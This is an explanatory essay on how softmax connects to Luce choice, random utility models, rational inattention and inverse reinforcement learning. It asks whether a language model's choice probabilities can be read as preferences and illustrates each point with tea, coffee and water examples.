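# Softmax outputs as Luce choice and random utility models: can a language model's choice probabilities reveal preferences?

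## What does it mean to read choice probabilities as noisy preferences?

Softmax is a formula that turns a list of scores into probabilities. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, use it to choose the next piece of text. Economists use the same formula to describe people who usually pick the option they like best but sometimes pick another. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, use it to infer the rewards an agent seems to pursue from its behaviour.

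Because the same formula appears in all three places, one could carry the economists' interpretation over to the language model and treat its probabilities as a measurement of what it prefers. Buchanan and Foster (2026) do roughly this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Economists must estimate people's utilities from their choices, but a language model's scores can be read directly, and Buchanan and Foster treat those scores as the utilities. They also test whether the resulting "preferences" are stable, because the formula does not guarantee it.

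### From scores to probabilities

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and the logits don't add up to anything in particular, so a further step has to make probabilities out of them. Softmax divides each logit by the temperature (a positive number that the user can often set), raises *e* to the result, and divides by the total over all tokens:

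$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a logit and *T* is the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "tea", "coffee" and "water", and that after the question "What would you like to drink?" the model computed logits of 1.95, 1.10 and 0. At temperature 1 the exponentials come to about 7, 3 and 1. They sum to about 11, so "tea" has a probability of about 7/11, or 0.64.

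| | tea | coffee | water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.95 | 1.10 | 0 |
| Exponential of the logit (rounded) | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Probability at temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Probability at temperature 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how far apart the probabilities of the three tokens are, but not their order. Close to zero, "tea" gets nearly all the probability, and at very high temperatures each token gets close to a third. At any given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The gap between "tea" and "coffee" is 0.85, which at temperature 1 is also their log-odds in nats, the natural logarithm of the ratio 7 to 3. At temperature 2, the same gap gives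 half the log-odds, about 0.42 nats.

### Rankings, and people who change their answers

To speak of choice, we need a menu, which is the set of options on offer in one choice, and a choice probability for each option, which is the probability that the chooser picks it from that menu. Buchanan and Foster put two investment portfolios in a prompt. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%; option B has 12% and 20%. The prompt ends with "I choose Option" and a blank, and the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" serve as the choice probabilities. Because softmax also gives every other token in the vocabulary some probability, Buchanan and Foster also measure the combined probability of "A" and "B".

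Textbook economics starts with a simpler chooser, who ranks all the options and takes the highest-ranked one available. A utility function represents this ranking by giving higher-ranked options larger numbers. If someone ranks tea over coffee over water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 work as well as 100, 2 and −40, because the ranking doesn't include how much better tea is. Calling these numbers "utility" doesn't imply anything about pleasure or felt desire. A chooser with this ranking always takes tea when it is available.

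People often give different answers when they face the same choice more than once. In a 1969 experiment, Tversky showed subjects ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between, and a large fraction of them gave different answers to the same question. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had subjects choose between lotteries for money and asked each question three times. When the repeats were far apart and unannounced, 90% of subjects changed their answer on at least some questions. When the repeats came in a row and subjects had been told so in advance, 71% still did. Nearly all the switching happened on questions where neither lottery was clearly better.

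Agranov and Ortoleva sort theories of why people answer the same question differently into three classes. Tastes may fluctuate with mood or circumstance, people may make mistakes in acting on stable tastes, or they may mix their answers on purpose, for example to hedge. If neither mood nor information changes between back-to-back repeats of a question, the first two classes predict no switching between them. Yet 61% of subjects switched in both settings, and 29% chose a coin flip at least once even though it carried a small fee. Of the subjects who switched between back-to-back repeats, 79% said in a closing questionnaire that they had done so deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that deliberate mixing was the main cause, though they grant that their data don't rule out tastes that change from one question to the next.

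A stable preference plus noise is therefore one of several plausible explanations for why people's answers vary, and it is no safer to assume when the chooser is software.

### Two ways to put chance into choice

Models of probabilistic choice came out of this problem, and two of them matter for softmax. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed the first in 1959. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) illustrates the motive with a panel of subjects who rank seven shades of red by brightness: ask the same person again later and the ranking will probably come out slightly different. Luce's idea was that each item has a true weight all the same, and that the weights govern how often each answer appears. Under the Luce rule every option has a fixed positive strength *w*, and the chooser picks it in proportion to its share of the total strength on the menu *M*:

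$$P(a \text{ from } M) = \frac{w(a)}{\sum_{b \in M} w(b)}$$

If tea, coffee and water have strengths of 7, 3 and 1, their choice probabilities are 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09, the same as in the table above at temperature 1. They match because the Luce formula becomes the softmax formula when each strength *w* is set to exp(logit / temperature).

The second idea is random utility, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. Here the chooser always takes the top-ranked option, as in the textbook, and chance enters earlier, in the ranking. Write *U* for utilities that vary at random from one occasion to the next:

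$$P(a \text{ from } M) = \Pr\big(U(a) > U(b) \text{ for every other } b \text{ in } M\big)$$

A woman's ranking of drinks might vary from morning to morning. On 60% of mornings she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, on 30% she prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and on 10% she prefers water to tea and tea to coffee. If all three drinks are available, she chooses tea with probability 0.6, coffee with probability 0.3 and water with probability 0.1. If there is no water, she chooses tea with probability 0.7, because tea is her second choice on the mornings when she prefers water.

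This second formula looks less like softmax, but it gives exactly the softmax probabilities when each option has a fixed utility plus its own random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like shape. Daniel McFadden, the economist who turned the idea into a working statistical method, recalled in Access Magazine that he had drawn on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. The method helped to predict how many people would use public transport, according to the Nobel Prize's page *Daniel L. McFadden*. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) calls the formula the "Luce–McFadden–Boltzmann" rule, adding the name of the physicist whose distribution for the states of a gas has the same form.

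Random utility models and Luce choice differ in where they locate the randomness. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) describes the first class as having a random utility and a deterministic choice rule, and the second as having a fixed utility and a probabilistic choice rule. Mechanically, a language model looks more like the second, since the prompt fixes the logits and randomness enters only when a token is sampled. But we can't tell from the probabilities alone which description is correct, because with the right noise both produce the same probabilities.

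### Two words with two meanings

The term "logit" can be confusing because machine learning and economics use it differently. In machine learning, it means a token's raw score before softmax. In economics, a "logit model" is the choice rule McFadden developed in the 1970s. From here on, "logit" by itself means the raw score, and "logit model" means the economists' choice rule.

"Random utility model" is worse, because its two meanings overlap. Buchanan and Foster use the phrase for McFadden's version, in which each option has a fixed utility and its own independent noise. Agranov and Ortoleva use it for a chooser whose whole utility function changes at random over time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) gives the two cases separate names and warns that data pooled from many people may look random only because different people want different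 things. Below, "random utility model" means any model in which chance draws a ranking of the options, regardless of the menu, and the chooser takes the top-ranked option available. "Independent-noise utility model" means the narrower case in which each option has a fixed utility plus independent noise, drawn from the same distribution for all options. The woman with her mornings fits the broad definition, but she fits the narrow one less easily, since we have no evidence that her choices vary because of separate noise on each drink.

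### Three readings of "tea, 0.7"

If a language model choosing between tea and coffee answers "tea" with probability 0.7 and "coffee" with probability 0.3, what, if anything, can we infer about its preferences?

One answer is that the model has a noisy preference for tea. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) give this reading a workable definition, describing preferences as stable dispositions to choose certain kinds of tasks. They tested 20 language models with forced choices between tasks and had each model carry out the task it picked, so that it did more than state a choice. Under their definition, the model's leaning towards tea must remain stable when irrelevant circumstances of the choice change, but the model need not feel anything about tea.

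The probability could also be a forecast of what people would write. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in text that people wrote, so a probability of 0.7 may mean that about seven writers in ten would say "tea" at this point. Each of those writers could have a firm ranking even if the model has none. Some applications depend on this reading, such as using models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) examined nine models in this role, with questions on air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model settled quickly on its own most probable answers, but the models agreed poorly with one another. If all nine were forecasting the same public's answers, most of them did it badly, but their probabilities would still be forecasts rather than preferences.

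Or the model may have a habit of favouring answers for their form, which has little to do with drinks. It might choose "tea" because the word is shorter than "coffee" or came first in the prompt. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked at questions with no right answer, such as what to name a child. They identified 29 aspects of short answers that might sway a model, including length, alphabetical order, popularity and the mix of vowels, and found that models leaned strongly and reproducibly for or against some of them. They call these leanings preferences, which is fair as a description of the statistics, but a leaning towards three-letter words would not show that a model favours tea as a drink.

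### Why one menu is never enough

The choice probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 are compatible with all three readings. Drawing more samples from the same prompt only estimates the 0.7 more precisely and can't show which reading is right. Fitting the Luce rule can't show this either, because any positive probabilities on a single menu fit it perfectly when the probabilities themselves are used as the strengths. A random utility model fits just as easily, with 0.7 of the weight on a ranking with tea at the top and 0.3 on one with coffee at the top.

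A set of choices from many related menus could count against a reading, because the reading requires choices from different menus to be consistent with each other. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes such data as a collection of menus together with the frequency of each option in each menu. Under the Luce rule, a chooser who takes tea over coffee with probability 0.7 and coffee over water with probability 0.75 has strengths in the proportion 7 to 3 to 1, and so must take tea over water with probability 0.875. Any other probability refutes the rule. Larger menus add their own constraints. The woman choosing her morning drink fits the strengths 7, 3 and 1 when the menu is tea and coffee, but she takes tea from all three drinks with probability 0.60, whereas the Luce rule predicts 0.64. Her odds of tea against coffee fall from 7:3 to 2:1 when water is added. *Multinomial logit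 processes and preference discovery* (2020) notes that Luce's axiom rules out such shifts, because it requires the odds between two options not to depend on what else is available.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that businesses already send lists of options to commercial models, get a probability for each option, and compare the probabilities across calls, tacitly assuming that an option's probability doesn't depend on the other options listed.

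Researchers have to change the menu in the prompt, so that the model computes new logits. If they only delete the token "water" from the softmax, the ratio of tea to coffee stays at 7 to 3 regardless of the model, because the remaining probabilities are all rescaled by the same factor.

Changing the wording and setting also helps to separate the readings. If we swap the order of the drinks, or the letters used to label them, a leaning towards tea will follow the tea, while a habit of choosing a particular position or letter will not. If we tell the model that the speaker is a barista in Rome, a forecast should shift towards coffee. Forecasts and preferences are the hardest to distinguish, because a good forecast of one writer with settled tastes would be as consistent across menus as the model's own settled tastes.

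## Why do the Luce rule and random utility lead to the softmax formula?

The Luce rule gives every option a fixed strength. In 1959 Luce derived these strengths from a condition on choice probabilities alone, proving that they must exist whenever the condition holds. Random utility models derive the same formula from hidden utilities and noise. Two other derivations need no noise in the utilities.

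### Luce's axiom

Suppose someone narrows a menu before choosing from it. Luce's Choice Axiom requires the narrowing to make no difference. For any smaller menu *B* inside a menu *M*,

$$P(a \text{ from } M) = P(a \text{ from } B) \times P(B \text{ from } M)$$

where the last factor is the probability that the choice from *M* is one of the options in *B*. A chooser with strengths of 7, 3 and 1 for tea, coffee and water avoids water with probability 10/11 and takes tea over coffee with probability 0.7. The product is 0.64, which is the probability of tea from the full menu.

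If we write the axiom once for *a* and once for *b* and divide, the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{P(a \text{ from } M)}{P(b \text{ from } M)} = \frac{P(a \text{ from } B)}{P(b \text{ from } B)}$$

This is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the ratio of two options' choice probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both.

Getting from IIA to the strengths takes a few lines, provided that every option has a positive probability in every menu. Let *w*(*a*) be the probability of choosing *a* when all the options are available at once. By IIA, in any smaller menu *M* that contains *a* and *b*,

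$$P(b \text{ from } M) = P(a \text{ from } M) \times \frac{w(b)}{w(a)}$$

Summing this over every *b* in *M* gives 1 on the left side, because the chooser must pick one option. So *P*(*a* from *M*) equals *w*(*a*) divided by the sum of *w* over the menu, which is the Luce rule with *w* as the strengths.

The choice probabilities determine only the ratios of the strengths, so strengths of 70, 30 and 10 give the same probabilities as 7, 3 and 1. We get softmax by defining a score *u*(*a*) = *T* ln *w*(*a*), so that the strength equals exp(*u*(*a*)/*T*). Multiplying every strength by the same factor then adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

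However, the exponential comes only from that last definition. Breitmoser (2018) points out in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* that any one-to-one function onto the positive numbers would have worked. For example, we could just as well define the scores for the strengths 7, 3 and 1 as their square roots, about 2.65, 1.73 and 1. So IIA lets us assign strengths to the options, but it gives no reason to think that the logarithms of those strengths measure anything.

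### Gumbel noise, step by step

In the random utility derivation the exponential comes from the noise. Each option has a fixed utility *u*(*a*), to which chance adds a noise term multiplied by the temperature, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total:

$$U(a) = u(a) + T\,\varepsilon(a)$$

The noise terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below *x* is *F*(*x*) = exp(−*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). Its standard deviation is about 1.28, and large positive values are more common than large negative ones. For example, tea, coffee and water might have utilities of 1.95, 1.10 and 0, with a temperature of 1. If their noise terms on one occasion are 0.2, 1.4 and −0.3, the totals are 2.15, 2.50 and −0.30, and the chooser takes coffee.

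To find how often *a* wins, hold its noise at some value *x*. A rival *b* loses if its own noise falls below *x* + (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))/*T*. Because the noise terms are independent, we can multiply these probabilities over all the rivals and then average over *x*, using the Gumbel density *f*(*x*) = *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>exp(−*e*<sup>−*x*</sup>):

$$P(a \text{ from } M) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f(x) \prod_{b \neq a} F\!\left(x + \frac{u(a)-u(b)}{T}\right) dx$$

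Every factor is an exponential, so multiplying them means adding their exponents:

$$P(a \text{ from } M) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-x} \exp\!\left(-S e^{-x}\right) dx, \qquad S = \sum_{b \in M} e^{(u(b)-u(a))/T}$$

The sum *S* includes *a* itself, which contributes 1. Substituting *y* = *e*<sup>−*x*</sup> leaves an easy integral:

$$\int_0^{\infty} e^{-Sy}\, dy = \frac{1}{S} = \frac{e^{u(a)/T}}{\sum_{b \in M} e^{u(b)/T}}$$

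For tea at temperature 1, *S* is 1 + 0.43 + 0.14 = 1.57, so the probability is 1/1.57, or 0.64. At temperature 2, *S* is 2.03 and the probability is 0.49. Both probabilities match the softmax table for the three drinks.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Holman and Marley, who had it before McFadden, and proves it with random waiting times. His proof amounts to a race between clocks that ring at random. If the clocks for tea, coffee and water ring on average 7, 3 and 1 times an hour, and a chooser takes the drink whose clock rings first, the chooser takes tea with probability 7/11. Removing water's clock doesn't change the rates of the other two, so the odds of tea over coffee are still 7 to 3, as IIA requires.

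### Thurstone's Gaussian noise

Thurstone had proposed much the same model in 1927, with noise from the Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve. He regarded this choice as provisional and suggested that others try triangular distributions, among others. For pairs his model is nearly impossible to tell from the Luce rule, as Luce himself showed with a table in his 1959 book. Take a chooser who prefers tea to coffee with probability 0.7 and coffee to water with probability 0.75, and work out what each model predicts for the other menus:

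| | Luce rule (Gumbel noise) | Thurstone's model (Gaussian noise) |
|---|---|---|
| Tea over coffee (given) | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Coffee over water (given) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Tea over water | 0.875 | 0.885 |
| Tea from all three | 0.636 | 0.658 |
| Ratio of tea to coffee in the menu of three | 2.33 | 2.39 |

The predictions for tea over water differ by one percentage point. An experimenter would need to ask that question about 4,500 times to put them two standard errors apart, even if the other two probabilities were known exactly. The last row shows that the model with Gaussian noise violates IIA, because the ratio of tea to coffee is 2.33 when only those two are available and rises slightly when water is added.

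Yellott shows that some kinds of noise other than Gumbel also avoid this when the data cover only pairs. A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their noise terms. The difference between two Gumbel terms follows the logistic distribution, but some other noise distributions also produce logistic differences. The formula for the known example fills a page, and Yellott doubts that anyone would want to build a theory of choice on it. Once the data cover a set of three options and all the pairs within it, models with Gumbel noise are the only independent-noise utility models equivalent to the Luce rule.

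The independence assumption is essential. Suppose a thirsty person's mood adds the same random amount to the utility of every drink. This doesn't change how the drinks rank, so it doesn't change the person's choices, but the noise terms are now correlated and needn't be Gumbel. We therefore can't conclude from IIA in someone's choices that Gumbel noise produced them.

Yellott also gives a more intuitive reason why the Gumbel distribution is special. Suppose someone can choose coffee, tea or milk, and is then offered ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee shouldn't change. In a noise model, the person now compares the best of the ten servings of each drink. The highest of ten Gumbel draws is again Gumbel, shifted upwards by a fixed amount. This shift is the same for all three drinks, so the choice probabilities stay the same. No other noise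 distribution has this property for every number of servings. If the noise has an upper and a lower limit, for example, the probability of choosing the drink with the highest utility approaches 1 as the number of servings grows.

### Randomizing on purpose

A chooser could also know its utilities exactly and set the probabilities itself. Many of Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects said that they had varied their answers deliberately. To model such a chooser, suppose it values variety as well as utility, and measure variety by entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The chooser picks the probabilities *p* that maximize

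$$\sum_a p(a)\,u(a) \;-\; T \sum_a p(a) \ln p(a)$$

The second term, including its minus sign, is the temperature times the entropy. At the best mixture, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't increase the total, so the marginal value *u*(*a*) − *T* ln *p*(*a*) − *T* must be the same for every option. So ln *p*(*a*) equals *u*(*a*)/*T* plus a constant, and since the probabilities must sum to 1, *p* is the softmax of *u*/*T*.

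With our three drinks and a temperature of 1, always choosing tea scores 1.95. Choosing each drink a third of the time scores 2.12, about half of it from entropy. The softmax probabilities score 2.40, the highest score of any mixture.

Economists have also used the same calculation to model an agent with a trembling hand, who must spend effort to choose the intended option reliably. The entropy term then represents effort saved, and the agent has no taste for variety. Under either interpretation, measuring randomness with something other than this particular entropy would generally give different probabilities.

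### Paying for attention

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, start from a chooser who doesn't yet know what the options are worth. A customer might have to read reviews or question the waiter before ordering. She can investigate anything she likes, as precisely as she likes, but information has a price, and she weighs the price against the better choice she expects to make. Matějka and McKay measure the amount of information by how much it reduces the entropy of her beliefs. This is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions she would need to ask. If λ is the price of a unit of information, her best strategy leads to

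$$P(a) = \frac{P_0(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} P_0(b)\, e^{u(b)/\lambda}}$$

Here *u*(*a*) is the option's actual value on this occasion, which she may never learn exactly. The weight *P*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) is her probability of choosing *a*, averaged over all the occasions she thinks possible. These weights act as a prior, but they aren't her beliefs. They follow from the strategy that is best given her beliefs and what she must give up to get information.

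Suppose she chooses coffee on 60% of occasions and tea and water on 20% each, and today's values are 1.95 for tea, 1.10 for coffee and 0 for water. With λ = 1, the exponentials of these values are about 7, 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 gives 1.4, 1.8 and 0.2. Dividing by the total gives a probability of 0.41 for tea and 0.53 for coffee, although tea is the better drink today. If the options had looked alike beforehand, the weights would have been equal and cancelled, leaving plain softmax with temperature λ.

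Breitmoser objects that the choice of information measure determines this result too. Shannon entropy, used here, is one of a large family of entropy measures, and no behavioural evidence favours it over the others. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for any model that adds random noise to fixed utilities and any one set of prior beliefs, some measure of information cost gives an inattentive chooser the same choice probabilities as the model.

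### Telling the mechanisms apart

A chooser with noisy utilities, one who randomizes on purpose and one who conserves attention can therefore all choose tea with probability 0.64, coffee with 0.27 and water with 0.09. We have to change the task to tell them apart.

One such change is to ask for the worst option. Suppose a chooser's best picks follow the Luce rule because of noisy utilities, and the worst pick is the option with the lowest total. Luce proved that the worst picks then can't also follow the Luce rule, unless all the options are equally good. Yellott explains that picking the lowest total is the same as reversing every sign and picking the highest, and a reversed Gumbel distribution is no longer Gumbel.

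With strengths of 7, 3 and 1, the noisy chooser names water as the worst of the three with probability 0.72. A chooser who uses the Luce rule for both best and worst choices, with strengths of 1/7, 1/3 and 1 for being worst, names it with probability 0.68. When there are only two options, both choosers give the same probabilities. But a noisy chooser who reverses the utilities and then adds fresh Gumbel noise also names water with probability 0.68, so a result of 0.68 would rule out only the first kind of noisy chooser.

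The three mechanisms agree on a single menu, but the third, the inattentive chooser, need not satisfy IIA when the menu changes. A new option may change what is worth finding out, and with it the weights *P*<sub>0</sub>, so the ratios between the old options' probabilities may change too. If the customer knows in advance that two dishes are identical, she ignores one of them. A new option can even make her more likely to choose an old one, which Matějka and McKay note is impossible in any random utility model.

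### What the probabilities pin down

Even if we assume that choices come from noisy utilities, the most we can recover from the choice probabilities is each difference in utility divided by the temperature, which is the log-odds between the two options. As with logits, adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, so we can't tell whether the chooser likes all three drinks or dislikes them all. Doubling both the utilities and the temperature doesn't change the probabilities either.

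Someone who chooses tea over coffee seven times in ten might have a strong preference but choose carelessly, or have a weak preference and choose carefully. For the inattentive customer, doubling everything at stake has the same effect as halving the effort required per unit of information. The same problem arises when comparing two choosers, because the one with the larger log-odds may have less noisy choices rather than a stronger preference. It also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from actions.

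Differences divided by the temperature are themselves meaningful only if the exponential is more than a convenient notation. McFadden secured this with an axiom that log-odds equal differences in utility. Breitmoser observes that this amounts to assuming softmax for pairs, after which IIA merely extends it to larger menus. He offers a replacement built from four conditions:

- IIA holds.
- Adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing.
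- Only an option's utility matters, so its label and position have no effect.
- The relative probability of two options doesn't depend on the utilities that other options have.

Together, the Luce rule and random utility imply that raising any option's utility by one unit multiplies its strength by the same factor, regardless of its starting utility. Only exponential functions grow this way, so strength must be exponential in utility, which gives the logit model. The proof also requires every probability to be positive and a wide enough range of options and utilities.

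The evidence on people in Breitmoser's survey tends to support the first two conditions and count against the others. Order, colour, default settings and round numbers influence choices. The amount of noise also seems to adapt to the range of values at stake. For example, across many experiments in which people share money, they behave much the same whether the sums are small or large. Breitmoser therefore favours a variant called the contextual logit model, which divides each utility by the range of utilities in that setting. In the ordinary logit model, doubling the three drinks' utilities at a fixed temperature raises the probability of tea from 0.64 to 0.83, but in the contextual version it stays at 0.64.

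IIA may have a good record in experiments partly because economists usually avoid offering options that closely resemble each other. A larger limitation for our purposes is that Breitmoser assumes the chooser has a utility function and that only its values are unknown. His theorem describes how utilities show up in choices if they exist, but it is doubtful whether a language model has them.

### Options that are never chosen

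These derivations require every option to have a positive probability. Softmax guarantees this because an exponential is never zero, but people do seem to rule some options out. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, describe Alice, who usually chooses wine over beer and occasionally chooses soda over beer, but never chooses soda when wine is available. Under the Luce rule, soda would then have a strength of zero, so she could never choose it from any menu, even over beer.

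Echenique and Saito solve this by letting some options dominate others. Alice first discards every dominated option and then applies the Luce rule to the rest. In the strictest version of their model, one option dominates another when the ratio of their strengths exceeds a threshold. For example, wine, beer and soda could have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, with a threshold of 5. The ratios of wine to beer and of beer to soda are both 3, which is below the threshold, so Alice chooses wine over beer, and beer over soda, with probability 0.75. The ratio of wine to soda is 9, so she never chooses soda when wine is available.

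This model needs a weaker condition in place of IIA, one that compares ratios only where both options have positive probability. The strengths are still unique up to a common factor if a chain of comparable options links every pair, as beer links wine and soda.

In practice, one can't observe the difference between a probability of zero and a very small one. If Alice's probability of choosing soda over wine were one in ten thousand, she would almost certainly never choose soda in a few hundred evenings. The Luce rule allows that probability, but only if soda is just as rare relative to wine on every other menu that offers both.

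### A canon of probabilistic rationality?

Luce wrote in 1977 that perhaps the greatest strength of his axiom was as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". He saw it as the natural probabilistic counterpart of a principle that the economist Kenneth Arrow had proposed for choices that don't involve chance. Under Arrow's principle, removing options that someone didn't pick shouldn't change their choice. But Ray, reviewing several conditions that share the name IIA, had written in 1973 that Luce's belonged to a different category altogether.

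*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) supports Luce's position with a theorem. It keeps the Choice Axiom in its original product form but drops the requirement that every probability be positive. The axiom then holds exactly when choice proceeds as if in two stages. The chooser first finds the best options according to a consistent ranking, as Arrow's principle demands, and then uses the Luce rule to pick among any that tie. The same behaviour appears in the Gumbel model as the noise shrinks to zero. The chooser picks the option with the highest utility, and if several tie, their choice probabilities depend on any differences in the average noise for each option.

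Alice fails this test. She sometimes takes beer over wine and sometimes soda over beer, so a consistent ranking would have to rank all three drinks equally. She should then sometimes take soda over wine, but she never does.

The inattentive customer is a more serious problem for the idea that the Luce rule is a canon of rationality, because she can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) even though she does as well as anyone can, given the effort it takes her to get information. If her behaviour is rational, then rationality doesn't require every chooser to follow the Luce rule.

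Satisfying Luce's choice axiom also requires little rationality in the ordinary sense. When every option has a positive probability on every menu, the ranking in the theorem of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues must treat all the options as equally good, and the differences between strengths of 7, 3 and 1 only affect how ties are broken. The axiom then requires only that choices from different menus fit together as conditional probabilities do. Someone who takes £10 over £20 six times in ten, and keeps to that ratio whatever else is on offer, satisfies the axiom.

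## How does inverse reinforcement learning infer rewards from noisy choices?

The derivations of softmax start from utilities and end with choice probabilities, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described early methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), assuming that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under that assumption, more than one reward function can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any agent, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

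How much this matters depends on the purpose. A robot can copy a skilled driver using any reward function that produces good driving, whether or not it matches the driver's motives. The reward function does have to match them if the goal is to learn what the driver cares about. Similarly, inferring a language model's preferences from its choices requires a reward function that matches those preferences.

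Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a world of states, in which each action moves the agent to a new state, sometimes at random. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The observer sees the policy, or actions sampled from it, and tries to infer the reward function.

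### Noisy actions

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the agent never errs. They suppose that it usually takes good actions and takes better ones more often:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

Here *s* is the current state, *a* is an action, *R* is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over all the actions *a′* available in that state. *Q*\*(*s*, *a*, *R*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* now and acts optimally afterwards. The higher the rationality parameter β, the more reliably the agent picks the better action. The formula is a softmax with *Q*\* as the score and 1/β as the temperature, and an agent that follows it is called Boltzmann-rational. Oddly, the agent can err at every step but values each action as if all its later choices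 will be optimal.

To infer the reward, the observer starts with a prior probability *P*(*R*) for each candidate and applies Bayes' theorem to the observed pairs of states and actions:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

Ramachandran and Amir can multiply the probabilities because they assume that the policy stays the same over time. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which suits the problem because the data are often consistent with several of them. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state where its best action leads at random back to the same state or to one of two others. The reward could be in any of these three states.

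They tested the method on simulated worlds with between 10 and 1,000 states. One agent had learned a nearly optimal policy by trial and error, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did for both agents.

### How the assumed noise changes the answer

Suppose a woman chooses tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the other three. Before seeing these choices, an observer considers two reward functions equally likely. Under the "tea" reward, tea is worth 2 units more to her than coffee. Under the "coffee" reward, coffee is worth half a unit more than tea. The observer also has to assume a value for β.

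| | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing tea under the "tea" reward | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Probability of choosing tea under the "coffee" reward | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Odds of the "tea" reward against the "coffee" reward after ten mornings | 4.0 to 1 | 1 to 7.8 |
| Posterior probability of the "tea" reward | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Suppose a woman chooses tea on seven of ten mornings and coffee on three, and an observer is deciding whether she strongly prefers tea or slightly prefers coffee. An observer who thinks she chooses carelessly will conclude that she prefers tea, but one who thinks she chooses carefully will conclude that she slightly prefers coffee. If β, which measures how carefully she chooses, is 2, a woman who strongly prefers tea would choose coffee on only 2% of mornings, so three coffees in ten are very hard to explain. A woman who slightly prefers coffee would choose tea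 on 27% of mornings, so seven teas in ten are easier to explain.

The reversal depends on the short list of candidates. If the observer allowed any difference in value between the drinks, the best fit would be 0.85 (the log-odds of 7 to 3) divided by β. Tea would be ahead by 1.69 units when β is 0.5 and by 0.42 units when β is 2, so the assumed noise would change only the size of the preference.

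### Noisy routes

An alternative is to apply softmax to whole courses of action. In Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the data were taxi journeys, and the model gives each complete route a probability:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\zeta)}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta \cdot f(\zeta')}}$$

Here ζ is a route and *f*(ζ) is its list of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The weights θ give the reward per unit of each feature, so θ · *f*(ζ) is the route's total reward. The formula has no separate rationality parameter β because scaling up all the weights has the same effect as raising β. Ziebart and colleagues derive the formula by requiring the model to match the average features of the drivers' routes and choosing the highest-entropy distribution that does so. Maximising entropy avoids assuming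 any preferences beyond those needed to match the averages.

The two formulas can disagree even when the rewards are the same. For example, three equally good routes might lead from A to B, one by its own road and the other two by a shared road that forks later. A driver who is Boltzmann-rational about actions sees two equally good roads at A and takes each half the time, then takes each branch of the fork half the time. The separate route therefore has a probability of 50%, and the other two have 25% each. On the way back from B, the driver meets the junctions in a different order, so the probabilities change. Under the maximum-entropy model, each route has a probability of one third in both directions.

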